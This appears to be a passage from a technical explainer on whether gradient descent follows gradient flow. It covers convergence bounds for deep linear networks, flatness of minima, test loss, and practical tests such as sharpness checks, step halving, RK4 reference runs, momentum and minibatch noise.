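Elkabetz and Cohen carry out the whole argument in one case, the single-output deep linear networks for which they bounded the growth of errors. They make the same assumptions as before, including that the initial weights are balanced and their product W_0 has norm at most 0.2. Let ν be the cosine of the angle between W_0 and the best linear predictor, so the excluded direction has ν = −1.

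Their Theorem 15 combines an analysis of the flow with the general step size condition. For n layers and ν ≥ 0.2, it guarantees a loss within τ of the minimum, for τ up to 1, if

η ≤ ‖W_0‖⁵τ / (n^{17/2} e^{7n+6} ln²(15n/(‖W_0‖τ))),

after about (2n/(‖W_0‖η)) ln(15n/(‖W_0‖τ)) steps. For three layers, ‖W_0‖ = 0.2 and τ = 0.01, the largest step is 5.3 × 10^{−24}, and the run takes 5.7 × 10^25 steps. In double precision, a step this small would not change the weights at all. Other settings give numbers that are worse:

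| Change from the base case | Largest η | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 × 10^{−24} | 5.7 × 10^25 |
| Target gap 0.001 | 3.5 × 10^{−25} | 1.1 × 10^27 |
| Initial norm 0.1 | 1.4 × 10^{−25} | 4.5 × 10^27 |
| Four layers | 3.9 × 10^{−28} | 1.0 × 10^30 |
| ν = −0.5 | 9.0 × 10^{−31} | 3.4 × 10^34 |

This bound is loose. For the three-weight network with equal weights whose product is 0.2, so that ν = 1, gradient descent with η = 0.1 brings the loss below 0.01 in 14 steps.

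Part of the excess comes from the training time. The theorem allows the flow a time of 300 to get within 0.005 of the minimum, while in the three-weight example it gets within 0.01 by t = 1.4. The larger part comes from how closely gradient descent must follow the flow. A weight error of 0.006 would be small enough for the loss alone, as in the example above. But the bound on how much errors can grow contains the factor e^{15n³tε/‖W_0‖}, which is more than e^{3,600} at t = 300 and ε = 0.006. To keep the exponent near 1, the proof has to keep gradient descent within about 0.0000016 of the flow. The other growth factor, n²e^{5(n−1)}/‖W_0‖², multiplies the bound by another 5 million. Substituting these values directly into the general condition gives a limit of roughly 10^{−18}, and simplifying the result to a closed formula lowers the limit by the remaining five orders of magnitude.

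So the theorem doesn't help in choosing a step size. Elkabetz and Cohen note that the η = 0.001 in their MNIST experiments is many orders of magnitude above the theorem's limit. The theorem is interesting because it makes almost no assumptions about the data. If the inputs have at least two dimensions and the initialization is random and balanced, the probability that W_0 points exactly away from the best predictor is zero, so gradient descent reaches the global minimum almost surely. Elkabetz and Cohen believe this was the first such guarantee for a network of fixed size with three or more layers. They call the convergence efficient because, for a fixed depth, the number of steps grows only polynomially as the target gap shrinks.

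### Does the cost have to grow exponentially with depth?

The factor e^{7n} in the theorem multiplies the number of steps by more than a thousand for each extra layer. Some networks do need a number of steps that grows exponentially with depth. Shamir (2018), in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, studies losses of the form f(w₁w₂⋯w_n), with a single weight per layer. He assumes that f increases with the product above −½, and that f stays well above its minimum there. The squared loss with target −1 is an example.

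He proves lower bounds for two kinds of random start:

- *Xavier initialization* draws each weight with mean 0 and variance 1. With probability exponentially close to 1, gradient descent needs a number of steps exponential in n to get within a fixed distance of the minimum loss, even with steps as large as e^{cn} for some constant c.
- *Near-identity initialization* sets every weight close to 1. For any step size below a constant, the number of steps is again exponential in n.

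The derivative with respect to one weight is proportional to the product of all the others, which is tiny for random weights. For Gaussian weights, the average size of each is below 0.8, so the average size of a product of 50 is below 0.8^50, or about 0.00001. In the near-identity case, all the weights first shrink together because the target is negative. Their product becomes very small, and training is very slow until one weight changes sign. Shamir also proves an upper bound that is exponential in n up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, so the lower bounds are nearly tight.

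This slowness comes from the gradient, which stays exponentially small everywhere within a fixed distance of a Xavier initialization. Gradient flow is therefore slow too, so reducing the discretization error wouldn't help.

The result also doesn't show that Theorem 15 needs its exponential factor, and Elkabetz and Cohen leave that question open. With a single input, ν can only be 1 or −1. Shamir's near-identity case with a negative target corresponds to ν = −1, which Theorem 15 excludes. At ν = 1, depth doesn't prevent fast convergence. If the weights are equal and their product is p, the flow is dp/dt = np^{2−2/n}(1 − p), which gets faster as layers are added. With 30 layers, η = 0.01 and an initial p of 0.2, gradient descent brings the loss below 0.01 in 22 steps.

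The answer for cases in between is unknown. A random start in 784 dimensions typically has ν within about 0.04 of zero. For ν below 0.2, even the proven time for the flow grows exponentially with depth. Shamir stresses that his theorems don't rule out training deep linear networks in general. He also ran gradient descent on products of two to eight 25-by-25 matrices, with minus the identity as the target, and concluded that exponential growth can occur there too, at least in some cases.

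### Low loss without following the flow

Gradient descent does not have to stay near the flow to reach a low loss. If β bounds the Hessian on the line between θ and θ − η∇f, Taylor's theorem gives

f(θ − η∇f) ≤ f(θ) − η(1 − ηβ/2)‖∇f‖².

By the *descent lemma*, the loss falls at every step for any η below 2/β, unless the gradient is zero. For a quadratic loss with curvature β and ηβ = 1.5, each step overshoots the minimum but still cuts the loss to a quarter of its previous value.

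The lemma is the discrete counterpart of df/dt = −‖∇f‖², and it has the same weakness. Adding it up over K steps shows that at least one iterate has

‖∇f‖² ≤ (f(θ_0) − f_min)/(Kη(1 − ηβ/2)),

so the gradient becomes small somewhere, but the run may be near a saddle. The lemma does remove the problem of the finite horizon. Once tracking has brought gradient descent to a low loss, the loss stays low for as long as η < 2/β holds along the rest of the run, even if the weights then drift away from the flow.

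For neural networks the difficulty is again finding β. The two-weight loss ½(xy − 1)² has minima with arbitrarily high sharpness, because the sharpness at a minimum is x² + y². Beneventano and Woodworth (2025), in *Gradient Descent Converges Linearly to Flatter Minima than Gradient Flow in Shallow Linear Networks*, avoid this problem by using a quantity that the flow conserves, (x² − y²)² + 4, which equals the square of the sharpness at the minimum where the flow ends. This quantity only decreases under gradient descent with moderate steps, so x² + y² never exceeds √(s² + 4), where s is its initial value.

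From x = 2, y = 1 this gives a limit of √29 ≈ 5.4. They use a conservation law of the flow to prove that gradient descent then converges to zero loss at a geometric rate for η below 2/5.4 ≈ 0.37. The proof does not require the two paths to be close. Above the local threshold 2/β the loss may still fall in the long run, as it does at the edge of stability, but the lemma no longer explains why.

Following the flow can even be undesirable. *The Gap Between Continuous and Discrete Gradient Descent* describes a network on which a large step size lets gradient descent escape a local minimum. It also proves that, for a certain class of functions, gradient descent takes a different path with large steps than with small ones, which can help it reach the global minimum.

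### Using the flow's convergence rate instead of its path

Sekhari, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *From Gradient Flow on Population Loss to Learning with Stochastic Gradient Descent*, take what is useful from the flow and drop the path. Assume that the lowest loss is 0. Their tool is a *potential*, a non-negative function V of the weights that satisfies, in the simplest case,

∇V · ∇f ≥ f.

If a nonnegative potential V falls at a rate of at least f along the gradient flow, then f(θ(t)) ≤ V(θ_0)/t, because the loss f never rises. For a convex loss with a minimum value of zero at θ*, V = ½‖θ − θ*‖² is such a potential.

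They also prove a converse. If the flow satisfies f(θ(t)) ≤ R(θ_0, t) for some rate R that meets mild conditions, then integrating R over all future times gives a potential. For example, if the loss falls as f(θ_0)e^{−t}, the integral is the loss itself. A proof that the flow converges can therefore give a function that one can also track along gradient descent.

On a convex loss, one step of gradient descent changes V by −η(θ − θ*)·∇f + ½η²‖∇f‖². The first term is at most −ηf by convexity, and ‖∇f‖² is at most 2βf, so V falls by at least η(1 − ηβ)f. Summing over K steps bounds the average loss by V(θ_0)/(Kη(1 − ηβ)).

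With β = 1, a start at distance 1 from the minimum and η = ½, the loss is below 0.01 after 200 steps. The tracking route needs about 108,000 steps for the same guarantee, even with the best split of the allowed error between the flow's loss and the weight gap. Both calculations start from the same facts about the flow.

Convergence of the flow alone does not guarantee that gradient descent reaches a low loss within a given number of steps, though. Sekhari and colleagues show that for any number of steps K there is a convex, continuously differentiable loss on which the flow, started at distance at most 1 from the minimum, reaches a loss of at most 0.1 by t = 5, while gradient descent from the same point fails to reach 0.1 within K steps, whatever its constant step size.

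If the size of the gradient is also bounded by a function of the loss, and the Hessian of V by a function of V, then gradient descent reaches a loss of order 1/√K after K steps, or 1/K under a further condition.

With random examples, the bound is of order 1/√K up to logarithmic factors, with probability at least 0.7, if the loss also limits the noise in the gradients. It holds for an iterate picked at random from the run. The method applies to non-convex problems such as phase retrieval, which means recovering a hidden vector from the squares of its products with random vectors.

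A good rate for the flow doesn't automatically give a potential that satisfies the extra conditions, so someone has to check them for each problem. Sekhari and colleagues list a general criterion as an open question, and they give no result for deep networks.

### Equal loss, different weights

Both routes can guarantee a low loss, but only tracking shows where the weights end up. In the earlier example of the two-weight network with loss ½(xy − 1)², the flow and gradient descent ended at different minima because the flow conserves x² − y², while each gradient step multiplies it by 1 − η²(xy − 1)². The table shows the effect for several step sizes, starting from x = 2, y = 1. The last column counts the steps until the loss is below one millionth.

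| η | Final x² − y² | Final sharpness | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | 3 | 3.61 | – |
| 0.1 | 2.96 | 3.57 | 14 |
| 0.3 | 2.70 | 3.36 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.68 | 2.61 | 6 |

All four rows end with zero loss. The sharpness at a minimum is √((x² − y²)² + 4), so a smaller imbalance between the weights means a flatter minimum, and the lowest possible sharpness is 2.

Over a run with small steps, the factors combine to change ln(x² − y²) by about −η times the integral of (xy − 1)² over training time. Hofmann works out this integral in closed form, and it equals 0.112 for a run starting from x = 2, y = 1. The drop in the imbalance is therefore proportional to the step size, which accounts for the 0.1% drop at η = 0.01 seen earlier. At η = 0.5 the formula predicts a drop of 5%, but the actual drop is 44%, because the formula assumes a smooth path and the run jumps across the curve of minima.

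Beneventano and Woodworth prove that the flattening happens in a wider network, with one input, one output and any number of hidden units. Each hidden unit has its own imbalance, and each step multiplies all the imbalances by the same factor. If the step size is below a limit set by the initial weights, each imbalance ends up strictly smaller than under the flow, but not zero.

They also find that a run that converges slowly shrinks the imbalance more, because the total shrinkage depends on the sum of the squared errors over the run. In the table, for example, η = 0.5 takes twice as many steps as η = 0.3 and ends at a flatter minimum.

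Hofmann credits Kreisler and colleagues with an earlier proof for networks with one weight per layer. They showed that the sharpness of the minimum that gradient flow would reach from the current weights decreases with each step of gradient descent.

### What follows for test loss

The same Taylor expansion applies to the test loss, which is also a function of the weights. If gradient descent is within ε of the flow, their test losses differ by at most ‖∇f_test‖ε + ½β_testε². At a minimum of the training loss, the training gradient vanishes but the test gradient usually doesn't, so the training loss changes in proportion to ε² and the test loss in proportion to ε. With β = 48 for both losses, a weight error of 0.006 and a test gradient of norm 1, the training loss is off by at most 0.0009 and the test loss by up to 0.007.

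If gradient descent closely tracks the flow, its test loss is close to the flow's, whether that loss is good or bad. So if the flow overfits, gradient descent does too. If a different argument, such as the descent lemma or a potential for the training loss, shows that gradient descent reaches a low training loss, that alone implies nothing about the loss on new data.

In the two-weight network, every minimum has xy = 1 and computes the same function, so, as Beneventano and Woodworth point out, flatness makes no difference to the predictions. Gradient descent therefore can't generalize better than the flow by finding flatter minima in this network.

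A nonlinear activation changes that, for example in the network v·tanh(wx) trained on the single example x = 1 with label 1. Every pair with v = 1/tanh(w) fits the example perfectly, but the prediction at x = 0.5 ranges from 0.5 for very small w to almost 1 for large w. Hofmann calculates the sharpness along this curve, and the flattest minimum is at w ≈ 1.22, where the prediction at x = 0.5 is 0.65.

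If the true relationship is y = x, the right answer is 0.5, and the sharpest minima come closest to it. If the true function rises quickly and then levels off near 1, minima with a large w do better. A preference for flat minima helps in some problems and hurts in others, and we can't determine which from the error bounds.

The evidence that large steps help on real networks is experimental. *The Gap Between Continuous and Discrete Gradient Descent* reports that noise from random examples is not enough to explain the success of stochastic gradient descent, and that large steps are essential for the best performance. Barrett and Dherin also found higher test accuracy with larger steps. Those experiments compare step sizes, so they can't show how much of the gain comes from flatter minima.

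Tsiolis and colleagues and Sekhari and colleagues do obtain guarantees about new data, because they analyze the loss averaged over the whole data distribution and use a fresh example at every step. Ordinary training goes through the same examples many times, so its steps follow the training loss and these theorems do not apply. Tsiolis and colleagues leave the reuse of data to future work.

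## How can one check whether a training run follows gradient flow?

Checking the loss curve takes the least compute. Gradient flow never raises the loss, so a step that raises the full training loss can't be following it. A falling loss doesn't show that the run follows gradient flow, because gradient descent can also lower the loss while it jumps from side to side across a valley. More sensitive tests take anywhere from almost no extra compute to many times that of the original run.

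### Comparing the step size with the curvature

One can check this by multiplying the step size η by the sharpness λ_max. Steps start to overshoot in the sharpest direction when the product exceeds 1, and they become unstable when it exceeds 2.

One can find λ_max by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the Hessian, which usually turns the vector toward the top eigenvector. Each Hessian-vector product takes about as much compute as a few gradients. For the full CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000 images, Cohen and colleagues saved time by computing the sharpness on only 5,000.

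Two successive gradients, g_k and g_{k+1}, give a rougher answer for free:

1 − (g_k · g_{k+1})/‖g_k‖².

On a quadratic, this is η times an average of the curvatures, weighted by how much of the squared gradient lies in each direction. A value above 1 means successive gradients point in opposing directions. Without the factor η, it is called the directional smoothness. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Heavy-Ball Momentum Method in Continuous Time and Discretization Error Analysis*, measured the directional smoothness for gradient descent on a small network with η = 0.1 and found values around 20, which is 2/η. Because the directional smoothness is an average, it can stay low after λ_max has crossed 2/η, until the gradient has a large component in the sharp direction.

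One has to repeat the measurement during training because of progressive sharpening. Cohen and colleagues also found that with batch normalization and very small steps, the sharpness could level off below 2/η at the iterates but cross 2/η between them. They found this by checking eight evenly spaced points between each pair of consecutive iterates.

The main weakness of this test is that it checks stability rather than accuracy. On the inverted bowl, for example, no direction curves upward, so every step size passes the test even though gradient descent falls further and further behind the flow.

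### Estimating the error of each step

The local truncation error is about (η²/2)‖H∇f‖, which takes one Hessian-vector product. It can also come from the gradients that training already computes. Since g_{k+1} ≈ g_k − ηHg_k, the error of the step is about

(η/2)‖g_k − g_{k+1}‖.

For f = ½θ² with η = 0.1, starting from θ = 1, the first two gradients are 1 and 0.9. The estimated error of the first step is therefore 0.005, and the true error is 0.0048.

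The two versions differ on ReLU networks because the Hessian does not reflect a kink that the step is about to cross, while the difference between the gradients includes the jump. With very small steps in single precision, however, g_k and g_{k+1} are nearly equal and rounding makes their difference inaccurate, so the Hessian-vector product is safer.

Adding up these estimates doesn't give the global error, because existing errors grow or shrink along the way. We can track that too by carrying a running estimate e_k of θ(kη) − θ_k, starting from e_0 = 0:

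e_{k+1} = e_k − ηH(e_k − ½η∇f(θ_k)).

This recursion gives the global error to leading order. Its two Hessian terms are combined, so each step still needs only one Hessian-vector product, plus memory for one more vector. After ten steps on the bowl, it estimates the error as 0.0194, and the true error is 0.0192. It assumes a smooth loss and a small error, so it fails when the iterates cross a kink or move far from the flow.

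### Rerunning with smaller steps

Run gradient descent again from the same weights with step size η/r, and compare step k of the original with step rk of the rerun. Both have then trained for time kη. For small steps, the original misses the flow by about ηE and the rerun by about ηE/r, with the same vector E. Their difference is therefore (1 − 1/r)ηE, and

error of the original ≈ r/(r − 1) × (rerun − original).

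With r = 2, the original run's error is about twice the gap between the runs, and the rerun's error is about equal to the gap. On the bowl with η = 0.1, the two runs reach 0.3487 and 0.3585 at t = 1. Doubling the gap gives 0.0196, which is 2% more than the original run's true error.

This estimate is valid only if the error is proportional to η. One can check this with a third run at η/4. If the error is proportional to η, the gap between the second and third runs should be about half the gap between the first and second. On the bowl, the ratio of the gaps is 2.07. A ratio near 1.4 would mean that the error scales as √η, as it can on a loss with many kinks. If the gap doesn't shrink, the steps are too large for the estimate to be meaningful.

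Elkabetz and Cohen used this method in their MNIST experiment. They tested a linear network as well as the ReLU network described earlier, both with two hidden layers of 50 units. They trained on 1,000 randomly chosen images with cross-entropy loss, no regularization, η = 0.001 and Xavier initialization. The reruns used r = 2, 5, 10 and 20, and together took 37 times as much computation as the original run.

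The comparison covered both the training loss and the weights. Smaller steps barely changed the loss curves. In both the linear and ReLU networks, the weights obtained with different step sizes drifted apart only slightly compared with the distance they traveled. Two small convolutional networks gave similar results, and changing the number of images made no noticeable difference.

Measuring the gap between gradient descent and the flow relative to distance traveled is a lenient test, though. On the bowl at t = 5 with η = 0.1, the gap is only 0.16% of the distance traveled, but 24% of the distance the flow still has to cover. Comparing only the losses is even more lenient, because runs can reach the same loss at different weights.

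Reruns also can't reveal a solution of the flow that gradient descent does not follow at any step size, such as the one that leaves the kink in the one-weight ReLU example.

### Why the MNIST match doesn't carry over to harder tasks

At η = 0.001 the stability threshold is 2,000, so the sharpness of even the VGG network that Cohen and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 would have crossed it only near its peak. Their run left gradient flow early because it used η = 0.16. Much of the difference between the two studies therefore comes from step size.

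The MNIST task was also easy, and sharpness rises less on easy tasks and in shallow networks. Cohen and colleagues found that it also rises less with smaller training sets. Sharpness should therefore rise relatively little in a network with two hidden layers trained on 1,000 images, although the narrow width of 50 units favors a larger rise.

For another task or a larger step, someone has to run the test again.

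### Integrating the flow with a more accurate solver

Comparing gradient descent with the flow itself requires a better solver than Euler's method. The fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, RK4, computes four gradients per step of length s:

- a = −∇f(θ)
- b = −∇f(θ + ½sa)
- c = −∇f(θ + ½sb)
- d = −∇f(θ + sc)

It then moves θ by (s/6)(a + 2b + 2c + d). On a smooth loss its global error is of order s⁴. On the bowl with s = 0.1, it reaches t = 1 after 40 gradients with an error of 3 × 10^{−7}, compared with 0.0046 for 40 steps of gradient descent.

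RK4 becomes unstable at steps above about 2.8/λ_max. Cohen and colleagues used steps of 1/λ_max or 0.5/λ_max, which are below this limit. Along the sharpest direction, an RK4 step of 1/λ_max multiplies the weight by 0.375, while gradient flow multiplies it by 0.368 over the same time. At half that step, the two factors agree to within 0.04%.

The number of gradients needed to follow the flow therefore rises with sharpness. If the VGG network's sharpness had been at its peak throughout, following its flow with steps of 1/λ_max would have taken about 133,000 gradients, compared with 329 for gradient descent with η = 0.16.

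Storing the weights at many times takes a lot of disk space. Cohen and colleagues multiplied the weight vector by a fixed random matrix with far fewer rows than there are weights, and saved only the product. If the matrix has p rows of standard normal entries, it multiplies the distance between two weight vectors by about √p. Dividing by √p recovers the distance, typically with an error of about 2% when p = 1,000.

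Plotting this distance against training time, and marking when the sharpness crosses 2/η, helps identify why the run departs from gradient flow. If the distance stays near zero until the crossing and then climbs, the cause is instability. If it grows from the start, ordinary truncation error or kinks are more likely. On a loss with kinks, the solver may itself be inaccurate, so repeating the reference run with half the solver step is a useful check.

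### Runs with momentum

Heavy-ball momentum adds a fraction μ of the previous step to each new one:

θ_{k+1} = θ_k − η∇f(θ_k) + μ(θ_k − θ_{k−1}).

If the gradient were constant, the steps would grow until each one had length η‖∇f‖/(1 − μ). The right comparison is therefore the faster flow

dθ/dt = −∇f(θ)/(1 − μ),

which moves ten times as fast when μ = 0.9. Nikola Kovachki and Andrew Stuart showed in 2020 that its error is of order η. Momentum also starts from rest. With μ = 0.9 and a nearly constant gradient, the run ends up nine full-length steps behind this flow, so a small lag at the beginning is normal.

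The heavy-ball analysis of Lyu and colleagues derives corrections to this flow to any order in η. After the first few dozen steps, the equation with one correction is

dθ/dt = −∇f/(1 − μ) − η × (1 + μ)/(1 − μ)³ × ½H∇f.

With momentum, the per-step error estimate has to include the factor (1 + μ)/(1 − μ)³, which is 1 without momentum and 1,900 at μ = 0.9. Part of this increase comes from the higher speed. Compared with gradient descent at step size η/(1 − μ), which moves equally fast, the correction is (1 + μ)/(1 − μ) times as large, or 19 times at μ = 0.9. On a bowl with curvature 1, momentum with η = 0.001 and μ = 0.9 eventually decays 12% faster than its comparison flow, while gradient descent with η = 0.01 decays only 0.5% faster than its own.

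Momentum also changes the thresholds for ηλ_max. On a quadratic loss with curvature h, solutions of the form θ_k = z^k satisfy z² − (1 + μ − ηh)z + μ = 0. The roots become complex, and the weight starts to oscillate, when ηh exceeds (1 − √μ)². This threshold replaces the 1 in the test for plain gradient descent. At μ = 0.9 it is only 0.0026, while the stability limit rises to 3.8. A run with momentum can therefore be far from its flow in the sharp directions while remaining well below the stability limit.

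The comparison flow follows the same path as ordinary gradient flow, only faster, so it can't explain a run that ends at a different minimum. Lyu and colleagues show this on a network with two weights, started at (2.8, 3.5). Momentum and gradient descent ended at different points on the curve of minima, and the comparison flow ended closer to gradient descent. With two corrections, the flow followed the momentum run more closely than with one or none. Rerunning with smaller steps still works as a check with momentum, provided μ stays the same.

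### Runs with minibatches

Sampling a random minibatch changes each step by an amount of order η, while the local truncation error is only of order η². The random changes partly cancel, so after a training time t they add up to a deviation of order √(ηt). A single minibatch run can therefore deviate from the flow by much more than the deterministic bounds, and the gap between two runs with different step sizes is mostly noise.

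We can separate the error caused by finite steps from the error caused by noise by running gradient descent on the full loss from the same weights. The step-halving formula also becomes usable again if we average the loss over many random seeds, because the error in the average loss is proportional to η. Ankirchner and Perko (2024) prove this for smooth problems in *A Comparison of Continuous-Time Approximations to Stochastic Gradient Descent* and calculate the constant of proportionality, which is the sum of a term from finite steps and a term from the noise.

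They then compare three continuous models for linear regression, in which every step uses a fresh batch of B examples:

- ordinary gradient flow;
- a flow with random noise of fixed strength, equal to the gradient noise at the minimum;
- a flow whose noise depends on the current weights, as the true gradient noise does.

Take one normally distributed feature with variance 1, label noise with variance 1 and a start at distance 1 from the best weight. To leading order, the average loss of stochastic gradient descent minus that of gradient flow at time T is

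η[(1/B − ½)Te^{−2T} + (1 − e^{−2T})/(4B)].

The −½ comes from finite steps, and the terms with 1/B come from noise. The last term doesn't shrink over time, because the weights keep fluctuating around the minimum. The table gives this difference for each model with η = 0.01 and T = 2, in units of 0.0001. At T = 2, the flow's loss is 92 of these units above the minimum.

| Batch size | Gradient flow | Fixed noise | Weight-dependent noise |
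|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.4 | 1.8 | −1.8 |
| 2 | 12.3 | 0 | −1.8 |
| 4 | 5.2 | −0.9 | −1.8 |
| 16 | −0.1 | −1.6 | −1.8 |
| 100 | −1.5 | −1.8 | −1.8 |

With small batches, gradient flow is by far the worst model. In this example it becomes the best of the three once the batch size B exceeds 8.7, and this threshold rises the longer the run fluctuates around the minimum. Its accuracy at large batches is partly a coincidence, because noise raises the average loss, finite steps lower it, and the two effects almost cancel at a batch size of 16. The same kind of cancellation lets the cruder fixed-noise model outperform the more realistic one. For features with heavier tails, the realistic model is the best over a wider range of batch sizes.

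A fourth model combines weight-dependent noise with the correction −(η/2)H∇f from backward error analysis, and has no error of order η. It was the most accurate model at every batch size tested in simulations of a one-weight regression. Each estimate averaged at least 100 million runs. Ankirchner and Perko warn that their ranking of the other three models doesn't easily extend to training that reuses a fixed set of examples, or to losses that aren't quadratic.

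Cohen and colleagues describe a test for neural networks that needs no model of the noise. At regular intervals during training, they sampled many batches and averaged the change in the full training loss that one step would cause. Gradient flow would always lower the loss, but in a network trained with η = 0.01 and batches of 32, the average change was often positive. Halving the step size or doubling the batch size would have made it consistently negative.
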